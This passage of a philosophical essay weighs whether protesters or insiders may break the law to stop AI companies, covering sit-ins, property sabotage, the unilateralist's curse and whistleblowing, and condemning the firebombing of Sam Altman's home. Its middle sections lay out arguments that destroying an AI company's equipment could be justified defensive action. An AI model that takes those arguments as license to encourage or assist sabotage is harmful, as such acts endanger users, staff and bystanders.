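This would give AI protesters fairly secure grounds for a sit-in, because nobody has to settle first whether the forecast is right. But it protects their opponents equally, and it doesn't extend to forcing the company to stop.

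Kimberley Brownlee put more weight on the protester's conviction in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012). In her view, people have a conscientious conviction only if they live consistently with the belief, apply it to others as well as themselves, do not evade the consequences, and are willing to explain themselves. She argued that someone who protests openly meets this standard better than someone who quietly refuses to take part, so the law should protect civil disobedience at least as well as it protects private conscientious objection.

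AI protesters often appeal to the consistency Brownlee describes. In a hunger-strike statement posted on the forum LessWrong under *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, Reichstadter wrote, "Let us act as if this emergency is real." The argument has some force, since people who expect a catastrophe within a few years but carry on as normal invite doubts about whether they believe it. But sincerity is evidence about the protester rather than about AI, because people can be consistent, open and willing to go to jail for a forecast that is badly wrong.

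Holdo, a political scientist at Lund University, goes further and argues that citizens may have a responsibility to disrupt. He draws on Jürgen Habermas, Hannah Arendt and Clarissa Hayward. Hayward thinks disruption makes people confront things they have preferred not to know. Holdo writes that scholars of democracy have never seriously disputed that protest is indispensable. That is true of protest in general, but scholars have disputed when protesters may break the law, as Dworkin's argument with the missile protesters shows.

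### The argument inside the AI safety movement

Many people who share Stop AI's fears reject its methods. Reichstadter and Kirchner had both belonged to Pause AI, which explicitly rejects breaking the law. Holly Elmore, who leads its American branch, told Fortune that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience.

People in AI safety have traditionally worked with labs, think tanks and governments, and have been cautious about campaigning partly because they want to be taken seriously, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Stop AI hasn't made cooperation easy. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, it has publicly criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known opponents of the race to build advanced AI. That seems unwise for a group whose strategy, according to its website, needs "a large enough group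 of people" to cooperate.

Supporters of disobedience often point to climate activism. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits groups such as Extinction Rebellion with some of the biggest government responses to climate change, and argues that disruption makes new policies seem acceptable. It acknowledges that one movement can't simply copy another. Its evidence is also mostly that the responses came after the protests, and governments might have acted anyway as the scientific findings grew more alarming and the weather got worse.

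The sharpest criticism of the 2025 hunger strike was that it was unlikely to work. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, a post on the same forum, argued that hunger strikes work by attracting public attention or by coercing someone. The commenter ruled out coercion and thought attention was highly unlikely because AI safety wasn't close to becoming a major public issue. A year later that forecast looks poor, though the strikers may not deserve credit for the change.

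A commenter on LessWrong agreed that Anthropic was more careful than its competitors but gave a different reason for choosing it. Many of its employees worry about safety, so a man on hunger strike at the entrance might start arguments inside the company. This is persuasion in Dworkin's sense, though the audience is much smaller than the voting public. Unlike most voters, some of those employees could also refuse to do the work.

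## The case for sabotage in defense of others

A sit-in works by changing people's minds, and a person who expects a catastrophe within a few years may doubt that there is time. Some philosophers and activists defend acts that Rawls would have ruled out, including secret acts and property destruction. They wrote mostly about racism, unjust governments and climate change, so it isn't obvious whether their arguments apply to an AI company.

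### Delmas, Malm and Brennan

In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), the philosopher Candice Delmas defends uncivil disobedience, which she defines broadly enough to include merely offensive acts. People who helped runaway slaves reach Canada had to be covert and evasive, because an open rescue would usually have failed. Delmas argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law can also create a duty to break it. One such reason is the Samaritan duty to help people in grave danger when the risk to the helper isn't excessive.

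The duty to rescue people in danger is the part of Delmas's theory that fits AI best, because people can be in danger without anyone oppressing them. But the duty no longer applies when helping requires too great a sacrifice, which a long prison sentence probably is. It also leaves open whether a rescuer may harm other people in the process. *Getting the duty to resist right*, a 2023 critique of Delmas, objects to deriving a duty to disobey from the principles behind the duty to obey. Delmas herself thinks that people must gather information and deliberate before they resist, and that they should do much of this with others, which is hard for someone planning in secret.

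The climate writer Andreas Malm made a simpler argument in *Should Environmental Activists Sabotage Fossil Fuel Infrastructure?*, a debate with Daniel Sherrell. He compared fossil fuels to "projectiles fired into humanity" and called sabotage a form of self-defense. The title of his book *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021) is a metaphor, and the book contains no instructions. Malm defends damage to property but not violence against people, a distinction that ArtReview considered important to the book. He doesn't expect one broken pipeline to matter much. According to The New Republic, he thinks activists must damage fossil fuel equipment so often and so badly that nobody can run it at a profit.

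Jason Brennan's *When All Else Fails* (2018) is about governments. In Reason's *When Nonviolence Isn't Enough*, Brennan writes that most people give officials a special immunity, because they think sabotaging or attacking an official is much harder to justify than doing the same to a civilian. He replaces this with a "moral parity thesis", which holds that whatever would justify defensive action against a civilian also justifies it against an official on duty, elected or not. The Libertarian Institute's *The Only Police Reform That Matters* (2022) quotes a passage in which he extends this to government property. A review in Reason notes that Brennan even thinks people may take government jobs to sabotage some operations from within.

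An AI company isn't part of the government, so a saboteur needs Brennan's thesis only if the company claims that a government license or contract protects it. The thesis only applies the ordinary rules of defense to officials, so it can't show that any particular act of sabotage is permissible. A reviewer worried in *When All Else Fails* (The Philosophers' Magazine) that the thesis is close to "a disguised tautology", because any feature that protected an official would equally protect a private person who had it.

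Critics also fear that people will misapply the theory. Brennan replied on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians that this is a problem for every moral theory. He argued that a theory permits an act when certain conditions hold, not when somebody judges that they do. He is right that misuse doesn't make a theory false. But a person deciding whether to destroy a company's equipment can rely only on their own judgment, and the unilateralist's curse is a reason to distrust that judgment.

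### How the defensive argument works

Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, turns the idea of sabotage as defense into an explicit argument:

1. Climate change will severely harm many people.
2. Certain companies culpably and wrongly contribute a great deal to it.
3. Anyone who culpably and wrongly harms others is liable to defensive harm, if that harm is effective and proportionate.
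4. The victims may inflict it, and so may other people acting for them.
5. Destroying a company's property can be both effective and proportionate.

Arridge concludes that such destruction is justified unless another consideration, such as danger to bystanders, outweighs the case for it. A person is "liable" to a harm if inflicting it wouldn't wrong them. For example, if Bob attacks you and you can save your arm only by breaking his finger, you don't wrong him by breaking it.

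According to Arridge, no philosopher of self-defense denies the third step. The argument depends mostly on the second and fifth steps, and both are weaker when applied to AI. For the second, Arridge argues that oil companies have long known that their products are extremely harmful and that alternatives existed. An AI company may know that a catastrophe is possible, but nobody knows that one will happen.

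Manson (2024), in *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, compares sabotage to destroying an attacker's weapon, and addresses the democratic objection that a saboteur who stops a lawful project seems to force a private moral view on everyone else. Manson answers that the right to life isn't a private view, and that nobody may reject it, whatever a majority has permitted. This is a good reply to people who don't care about the victims, but AI companies and their critics agree that human extinction would be terrible and disagree about how likely it is. A saboteur who acts on a disputed forecast forces it on the public, which is objectionable for much the same reason as forcing a disputed value on it.

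McLaughlin and Jubb (2026) reject the whole approach. They argue in *Not just war* that the dominant contemporary theory of just war, which models war on individual self-defense, cannot justify violent climate protest. One difficulty for any such justification is that a single source of emissions adds very little to any particular person's danger. That difficulty is smaller for AI because, if the worst fears are right, one system might endanger everyone by itself.

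A saboteur who can't show that the company is liable might try a lesser-evil justification instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains the difference with a runaway trolley. An engineer may turn it away from five people and toward one worker, who has done nothing to lose the right not to be killed. The engineer may override that right only because the good is much greater than the harm. Most people think the engineer would owe compensation. Some philosophers think the worker may fight back, though Helen Frowe disagrees. Someone who is liable to be harmed, by contrast, can't claim compensation and may not resist.

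A saboteur who relies on the lesser-evil justification therefore admits to infringing the company's rights and owes it something for the damage. On some views, the company's guards may also use force to stop even justified sabotage.

### Developers who act lawfully and in good faith

The law doesn't settle who is morally liable, since a lawful act can violate someone's rights, as returning fugitive slaves did. Good faith is a harder problem than legality. Philosophers discuss it using the case of a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and will kill a pedestrian unless the pedestrian blows it up with her inside. The main accounts of liability disagree about whether she is liable, and they disagree in the same way about a developer who sincerely but wrongly believes that a system is safe enough when it would kill people.

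| Account | What makes a person liable | Is the good-faith developer liable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability (Kimberly Ferzan) | Being to blame for an unjust threat | No, if the belief was reasonable |
| Causation (Judith Jarvis Thomson) | Being about to violate someone's rights, even helplessly | Yes |
| Responsibility (Jeff McMahan) | Being morally responsible for an unjust threat, even without blame | Probably, if the developer knew the work was risky |
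| Moral status (Jonathan Quong) | Being responsible for a threat and treating the victim as lacking a right | Only if the work treats people as having no right against the risk |

McMahan's account is probably the most useful to a saboteur. The driver chose a risky activity, so McMahan thinks it is fairer for her to suffer the harm from her bad luck than for the pedestrian to suffer it. Someone who builds AI while warning that it might kill everyone has taken a far larger risk than someone who drives to work.

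But McMahan's account makes liability depend on the facts. If the system is safe, the developer threatens nobody, and the saboteur has taken a risk and been wrong. In another of McMahan's cases, a homeowner mistakes an innocent visitor for the visitor's identical twin, an escaped murderer, and aims a shotgun at him. She isn't to blame, yet McMahan thinks she is liable to defensive force. A saboteur with a reasonable but false fear is in a similar position, but may have had months to check, while the homeowner had to decide in seconds.

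Quong thinks the careful driver isn't liable, because everyone benefits from a practice of prudent driving and so nobody has a right that others refrain from it. AI companies and their critics disagree about whether building advanced AI is a justified practice of this kind.

Many developers also argue that someone more reckless will build the technology if they don't. If they are right, they might have a lesser-evil justification of their own, and McMahan, Quong and Frowe all hold that a justified person isn't liable. On Quong's account, they would escape liability even if they were wrong about their rivals, because they never denied that other people have rights. David Clark counts this as a fault in the account, and it seems to be one, since a developer could avoid liability just by sincerely believing a convenient claim about its rivals.

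Nobody has resolved these disagreements, so a saboteur can't be confident that the developers are liable. The uncertainty matters less when the saboteur damages property than when they harm people, because a company can recover from a wrongful loss of equipment.

### What a saboteur owes to users

If a catastrophe really is coming and the company is liable, destroying some of its equipment is easily proportionate. The harm to everyone else who relies on that equipment is harder to justify. Unlike an attacker's knife, a company's computers may be serving a hospital and a school while they run the system that somebody fears.

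McMahan uses a separate test, wide proportionality, for harm to people who aren't liable. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, he argues that a defender may not kill one innocent bystander as a side effect of saving one victim, because the harm to the bystander must be substantially less than the harm prevented. Losing an AI service is usually a much smaller harm than dying, but a patient whose treatment depends on the service could die without it.

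A saboteur might reply that users support the company with their money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which 110 helpers are each paid $20 to pour a liter of water into a bath so that a murderer can drown someone. It seems plausible that the victim is permitted to kill one of them to escape, even though no single liter makes a difference. But the helpers know they are joining a murder, whereas a nurse who uses an AI system to check a prescription is trying to help a patient. Several writers also think civilians contribute too little to unjust wars to become liable to lethal force.

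The harm to users also weakens an argument from fairness that Arridge discusses. Ten-Herng Lai and Chong-Ming Lim argued that sabotage can be fairer than blocking a road, because it burdens the polluter and spares ordinary drivers. At an AI company, sabotage could easily be less fair than a blockade, because an outage affects users who have never heard of the dispute, while a blocked lobby inconveniences the staff.

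A saboteur would owe users at least a warning early enough to keep anyone from getting hurt, and compensation for their losses. Both are hard to provide while acting secretly, and few individuals could afford the compensation. Arridge suggests that saboteurs may not be responsible for all the wider economic effects of their acts, because markets and governments intervene. That is reasonable for a rise in the price of oil, but an outage is an immediate and predictable result of disabling the equipment. Arridge also argues that much greater benefits to future people could outweigh a temporary harm, but this works only if the sabotage is likely to produce those benefits.

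The people a saboteur wants to protect may not want to be protected. Jonathan Parry argues that a rescuer deciding whether a rescue is justified must not count the benefit to anyone who validly refuses it. He imagines five people in an elevator whose cable an attacker is cutting, and a rescuer who can stop the attacker only in a way that also kills a bystander. If saving five people would justify the bystander's death but saving four would not, a single refusal makes the rescue wrong.

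Many people want AI development to continue, some because they hope for better medicine. Even without counting them, an enormous number of lives would be at stake if the danger were certain, so Parry's rule wouldn't defeat the case for sabotage. The rule would matter more if the danger were doubtful and the harm to users serious. Critics say the rule gives a minority of victims a veto over everyone's defense. A similar problem arises over who may lead a resistance movement. A reviewer of *A Duty to Resist* pointed out that a nonviolent party won most nationalist votes in Northern Ireland throughout the IRA's armed campaign.

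### Necessity and a reasonable chance of success

A defender should normally use the least harmful means available, but the chance of success matters too. Suppose that killing an attacker has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking the attacker's arm has a 10% chance. Most people would accept that killing is necessary. If breaking the arm had a 70% chance, the need to kill would be much less clear.

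Arridge wants a looser condition. An attacker might be so ticklish that a feather would stop him, but the victim can't be expected to know this and may hit him instead. In the same way, peaceful protest might stop an oil company but be less likely to work than sabotage. This reasoning supports the more harmful option only when that option is fairly reliable. Sabotaging an AI company is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, so a gentler option doesn't have to be very promising to be the better choice.

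Manson's main example shows how hard it is to judge whether sabotage succeeds. Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya damaged an American oil pipeline and its construction equipment, and later received prison sentences of eight and six years. Manson cites estimates by the group Stop Fossil Fuels that the pair caused about $6 million of damage and delayed the pipeline by two months, roughly as long as a public campaign of thousands of people did. But the damage was less than 0.17% of the pipeline's budget, and oil eventually flowed through it.

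Manson suggests that an act that achieves little by itself could still be a necessary part of a promising long-term strategy, which is close to Malm's view. Each saboteur's justification then depends on what many other people do, and a lone saboteur can't assume that anyone will follow. Briefly delaying one AI developer might even help a less careful competitor.

Sabotage could also damage the movement it is meant to help. Malm points to the suffragettes, some of whom broke windows and started fires before British women won the vote. In *Sabotage is the wrong climate radicalism*, Brian Martin responds that other writers think the suffragettes won in spite of these methods. It is hard to tell who is right, because the movement used peaceful and destructive methods at the same time.

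Manson mentions some evidence that the public disapproves more of environmental sabotage when green parties are gaining support. If the same is true of AI, sabotage would be especially unwise now that opposition to AI companies has become popular. Sherrell likewise thought that sabotage would make the climate movement less able to bring about change.

Some philosophers think resistance can be justified even when it is hopeless. In their view, a man surrounded by killers may shoot one of them even though he will die anyway, because he is defending his honor or protesting against the wrong. That reasoning can't justify an outage that harms innocent users, especially when a protester could sit in a doorway instead. The defensive argument is much more persuasive for an operator who halts a system that is about to hurt someone, because halting it can prevent the harm directly without destroying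 anything.

### Why the argument does not extend to people

On April 10, 2026, an attacker firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were investigating whether the accused, a man from Texas, had help. He appeared in court on July 8, when the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing and more details emerged about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

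Attacks like this one are wrong, and the defensive argument doesn't support them. A person can be liable to lose some property without being liable to injury or death. Accounts of liability differ on whether developers who act lawfully and in good faith are liable, and nobody should risk another person's life on the basis of a contested theory and a contested forecast. A fire at a house also endangers family members and neighbors, who aren't liable on any of these accounts.

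Violence against people would also be unnecessary. Manson argues that objects almost always play a part in environmental destruction, so targeting them is nearly always a less harmful option than attacking a person. The feared harm from AI comes from a system that could keep running whatever happened to the people who built it. A company can replace an executive, and its competitors would carry on. If a killing leaves the feared harm just as likely, it can't be justified as the lesser evil.

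Manson also argues, correctly, that killing would be disproportionate because it would terrorize people and invite repression. But someone convinced that everyone is about to die can make almost any harm look proportionate. Liability, necessity and success are safer grounds for ruling out violence, because higher stakes don't make a harmless person liable or a useless attack effective.

Unlike these other writers, Brennan denies that officials have any special immunity from being attacked or killed in defense of others, as Sepe explains in a review of *When All Else Fails*. But Brennan keeps the ordinary conditions on defensive force, and an attack on an AI executive wouldn't meet them.

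The distinction between property and people is harder to maintain in practice. Prospect's *The great schism in eco-activism* (2026) reports that some environmental activists were excited when a gunman killed the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024, and that one veteran activist called the shooting "great". Damaging property can also hurt people by accident. A commenter on Crooked Timber's *What to do about climate change (3)* (2022) couldn't think of a way to destroy a pipeline without risking injury.

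Manson concludes that if no argument can separate sabotage from attacks on people, then environmental sabotage should never be permissible, because allowing it would legitimize murder.

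## The case against acting on one's own judgment

Anyone who breaks the law to stop an AI system relies on their own estimate of the danger and of the good the act will do. Critics of unilateral action think that even a sincere, well-informed person should usually hold back, because the people who feel surest about such an act have often misjudged it.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat was sincere and well informed. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power and resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for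 a Principle of Conformity*, give his disclosure as a possible example of the curse, though they think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to act.

### How the curse works

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" models a group of people who care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. Nobody knows the step's true value. Each person's estimate equals that value plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. Each person acts if their own estimate is above zero.

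Suppose an action is harmful, and each person has some chance, *p*, of misjudging it badly enough to think it is good. The chance that all *N* people hold back is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the harm is the same size as a typical error (one standard deviation), *p* is about 16%. Someone then acts about half the time in a group of four and 58% of the time in a group of five.

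The highest estimate in the model decides what happens, which causes trouble even though nobody is selfish or biased and the average estimate is about right. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder valued the item most and has therefore probably overpaid.

The curse also applies when any one person can block something good, as when a single permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. An engineer who halts an AI system is in the same position. If 20 engineers can each halt a system that does far more good than harm, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that halting it would be best, the chance that at least one of them halts it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 100 engineers, it is about 99%. To reduce the risk for the group of 20 to 5%, each engineer would have to cut their error rate to about 0.26%.

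Members of a large group can be more cautious with little risk that nobody will act against a real danger. If a system is dangerous and each of 20 engineers has only a 20% chance of seeing this and acting, the chance that at least one acts is still about 99%. But if only one person can act, there is no unilateralist's curse, and extra caution could be disastrous. The number of people who could take the step therefore matters. Only a handful may be able to halt a particular system, whereas thousands of employees could leak something and almost any adult could damage a building.

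The model exaggerates the risk by assuming that everyone who thinks the step is good will take it. Most people who approve of a crime don't commit it. If only one in ten of the mistaken engineers would risk prison, the chance of a wrongful halt falls from 64% to about 10%. Criminal penalties therefore already provide some of the restraint that people would otherwise have to exercise on their own, which is a reason to keep them even though some lawbreakers will turn out to be right.

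### When people make the same mistake

The 64% figure also depends on the errors being independent. Engineers at one company read the same reports and talk to each other, so they are likely to be wrong together. Suppose a safety report they all rely on has a 4% chance of being misleading, and that if it is, they all wrongly decide that the system must be stopped. If it isn't, each has about a 1% chance of making that mistake independently. Each engineer still has about a 5% chance of being wrong, but the chance that at least one of them wrongly acts is much lower than 64%.

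| People able to act | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors | Entirely shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 22% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 66% | 5% |

When engineers tend to make the same errors, it is less likely that any of them will act rashly, but their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right. The chance that three engineers all wrongly favor halting the system is 1 in 8,000 if their errors are independent, but about 1 in 25 if their errors are mostly shared. Two colleagues may agree with an engineer only because all three trusted the same report.

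People who are worried about AI often talk to others who share their worry, which can make their own fears seem moderate to them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median estimate of around 50% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The questions differed slightly, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

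Asking several chatbots is also a poor check on one's own judgment. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the survey's question to 241 language models. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, whereas the researchers' ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 separate people.

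### Talking, discounting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should become less likely to act alone, enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone did the same. They suggest three ways of doing this.

The first is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can fail if people don't know who else is in their position, or if they still disagree after a full discussion. Sometimes the disputed action is sharing the information. Discussing a crime in advance can also expose everyone involved to a conspiracy charge, as the activist Wayne Hsiung found after the farm rescues in California.

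People can also discount their own estimates, as a sensible bidder at an auction does. They ask what the act would probably be worth if everyone else who could take it had judged it harmful, because only then does their own decision make a difference. In one version of the model, each person should act only if their estimate is above zero by about half a typical error when two people could act, and by a full typical error when four could.

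Other people's disagreement can greatly reduce how confident someone should be in their own judgment. Suppose an engineer starts out 50% confident that halting a system would do good, and has an 80% chance of recognizing a good halt and a 5% chance of endorsing a bad one. On concluding that the halt would be good, the engineer should be about 94% confident. If an equally reliable colleague has independently reached the opposite conclusion, that falls to 77%, and a second such colleague lowers it to 41%. This reasoning applies only to colleagues who actually disagree, since those who have merely done nothing may share the engineer's fear but be afraid of losing their jobs.

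Exact calculations like this are rarely possible, so the third remedy lets people keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a group or an authority, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would lift the curse, though nobody would accept it. Under more realistic rules, people would follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until a February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, which produced guidelines for continuing the work.

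It is less clear who should get a vote. If two of the three people who could take a step approve of it, but nearly all of the millions of others it would affect object, a vote among the three looks like a poor guide. An AI catastrophe would affect the public as well as engineers, and an engineer who imagines asking only colleagues may get a different answer from one who imagines asking the public.

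### What disagreement among experts implies

Experts disagree about the danger, which leaves a worried person little to defer to. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, most of whom did not name existential risk as their main worry. These findings are compatible, because a person can worry most about something else and still think a catastrophe fairly likely. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026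 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Deferring to the average researcher would reduce many activists' fears without removing them. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something close to it was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Someone who came down from 70% to 5% would still believe the chance was one in twenty, and most people would want drastic measures against a risk that size. So disagreement about the danger doesn't by itself show that the danger is too small to act on.

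A stronger objection is that people who agree about the danger disagree about what would help. Holly Elmore of Pause AI shares much of Stop AI's fear, but she threw its founders out of her group for wanting to break the law. Her disagreement should worry a would-be lawbreaker more than a skeptic's, because it can't be put down to complacency about AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That is impressive support for a policy, but a researcher who wants governments to slow the whole field can still think it useless or harmful for one engineer to disable one company's system.

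Experts also disagree about whether there will be a warning. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some of them expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of the world's population. Someone who expects this has a good reason to wait, unlike someone who expects the first disaster to leave no chance to respond, and nobody can prove either of them wrong in advance.

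### No hearing and no appeal

When a government agency closes a dangerous factory, the owners can normally see the evidence, answer it and appeal. If the agency made a mistake, the owners may be able to sue, and voters can replace the politicians in charge. Someone who secretly disables an AI system gives the company none of these protections and gives its staff and users no say. This is the usual objection to vigilantes, and it applies even when they have the right target.

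In *R v Jones* (2006), a House of Lords case about protesters at the Fairford air base, Lord Hoffmann refused to judge such people as if each were "the sheriff in a Western, the only law man in town," and wrote that "the law will not tolerate vigilantes." He also quoted a Scottish judge's warning that people who put their own opinions above everyone else's are "not only the good or the bright or the balanced."

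That warning is relevant to AI. Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) reported in July that violent threats against AI companies were rising and had led to security incidents. A philosopher who defends careful sabotage as a last resort can't control who acts on the argument.

The objection is weaker when no official body is responsible for the danger. Lord Hoffmann relied partly on an earlier case about protesters who threatened to dig up genetically modified crops. They had no defense because a government department was already responsible for protecting the public, even though it had licensed the crops and clearly wasn't going to intervene. The protesters could have challenged that license in court, but there is no license to challenge when an AI system didn't need any agency's approval.

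The objection also doesn't fit most sit-ins, because a company can call the police and carry on working. Lord Hoffmann himself wrote that civil disobedience has "a long and honourable history," provided protesters keep a sense of proportion and accept the penalty. Accepting the penalty makes a protester accountable afterwards, but it doesn't give a company a hearing before someone destroys its equipment, so the charge of vigilantism is much more serious against a saboteur.

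### The same permission for the other side

Suppose an engineer believes slowing AI down would be the real catastrophe. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. When a frightened colleague halts a system, this engineer secretly restarts it and hides a failed safety test so that regulators won't delay the next one. The engineer is sincere, has thought hard about the question and believes millions of lives are at stake. Anyone who thinks those facts would justify the colleague's halt seems committed to accepting that they justify the restart and the cover-up too.

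Lord Hoffmann's list of English cases involving similar claims includes protests against nuclear weapons, abortion, fox hunting and a new road. A rule that lets people commit crimes when they sincerely believe their cause is important enough would have to cover all of these protests.

Jason Brennan's answer to critics who feared misuse of his theory also applies to the two engineers. At most one of them is right, and morality permits only that one to act. But neither engineer can use this to decide what to do, so people in their position need a rule they can follow without already knowing who is right.

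The symmetry argument doesn't rule out all unilateral action, though. People sometimes claim self-defense mistakenly, but every legal system still allows it, because an attack is usually visible and others can check the facts afterwards. The same goes for an engineer who halts a system while it is issuing lethal doses to patients. Other people can read the logs, and an engineer on the other side of the debate would probably do the same. The argument is strongest against letting people act on forecasts that nobody else can check.

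Opponents of AI sometimes say that the two sides aren't symmetrical, because a pause, unlike extinction, can be reversed. This is a good argument for being more cautious about building AI than about pausing it. But an engineer on the other side would certainly point out that the delay would also be irreversible for patients who died waiting for a treatment.

### Companies act alone too

Protesters can fairly say that the companies acted on their own judgment first, since releasing a system that might endanger everyone is also a unilateral decision. Stuart Armstrong made a version of this point about technology companies in general. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he accepted the model but argued that institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials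 exist to catch them. He thought the curse mattered most where society has no such protections, and named future AI as an example. He wanted large technology companies to consider the curse when making decisions about their own products.

The same model can also be used against the AI companies. If five of them each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one releases such a system is 23%. The real figure could well be higher, because the companies profit from release, which may bias them towards it. Some of their own staff are alarmed. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade," in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more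 than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to laws only where universal deference would lift the unilateralist's curse, so the principle of conformity isn't a blanket requirement that protesters respect the law. A law that leaves each company free to decide for itself doesn't lift the curse, and even an effective national law could let the most optimistic country decide for the rest.

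However, a company's unilateral act doesn't make an engineer's judgment any more reliable. If 20 engineers can each veto a release, the most pessimistic of them decides, so the unilateralist's curse applies to vetoes as well as releases. A better remedy is an agreement or law that binds the companies, like the microbiologists' pause on recombinant DNA research. A protester can reasonably complain that no such agreement exists and demand one, but that complaint supports a blockade calling for regulation better than it supports sabotage.

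### Dissenters who were right

Conformity can also keep the one person who has understood the danger from speaking up. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists people who defied those around them and did enormous good, including Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands. It argues that society already discourages dissent through punishment, loyalty to friends and lost promotions, so a principle of conformity would strengthen a bias that is too strong.

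Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a secret history of American policy in Vietnam known as the Pentagon Papers, is a problem for their own view. Most people with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imaginary vote among them. One answer is that the vote should include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know. Another is that people remember the successes of unilateral action more than the failures. Thomas Austin also acted on his own judgment when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because they "could do little harm," and the rabbits went on to devastate large areas of farmland.

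A commenter on the forum post better explains why Ellsberg's case is different. Many of the people who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so they weren't judging only by the common good, as people in the model do. AI company employees who own shares in their employer are in a similar position. Their disagreement should count for less than that of colleagues with nothing to lose, though it still counts for something.

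The post also mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm. Petrov had minutes to decide and no equally informed colleagues to consult, so the curse hardly applied to him. Semmelweis is a harder case for defenders of conformity, because most of his colleagues disagreed with him and were wrong. But he could show that fewer patients died when doctors washed their hands, while a person who predicts human extinction has no comparable way to prove it to doubters.

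Another commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A researcher who follows this advice can keep telling everyone that the company is wrong. This preserves most of the value of dissent, unless the evidence that would persuade people is confidential.

### Acts that leave the decision to others

The curse is milder when other people can undo the act. Some factories, for example, deliberately let any worker stop the production line. A 64% chance that somebody acts needlessly may be tolerable if the act halts a system for an hour, but not if it destroys equipment that hospitals depend on. Even reversible acts can waste a lot of effort, and Bostrom and colleagues warn of a "costly tug-o-war" between people who disagree, like the two engineers who keep halting and restarting the same system.

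Disclosure is irreversible, but it can still let others decide what to do. An insider who privately shows a regulator a failed safety test is rather like Armstrong's chemist. If the insider has misread the test, the regulator can investigate and take no action. The insider has decided alone only that someone with authority should look at the evidence.

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public from scrutinizing policy. In doing so, they decided for everyone that the information should be available to any government that wanted a bomb.

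## When an insider may expose a dangerous system

An employee who reveals a hidden test result breaks a promise, but the company's systems keep running and the people who rely on them lose nothing. The company may lose customers, but it has little claim to those who bought its product only because it hid a danger from them. Disclosure is therefore much easier to justify than sabotage. It also gives people new evidence about a danger, which a blockade can't do even if it draws attention to the danger.

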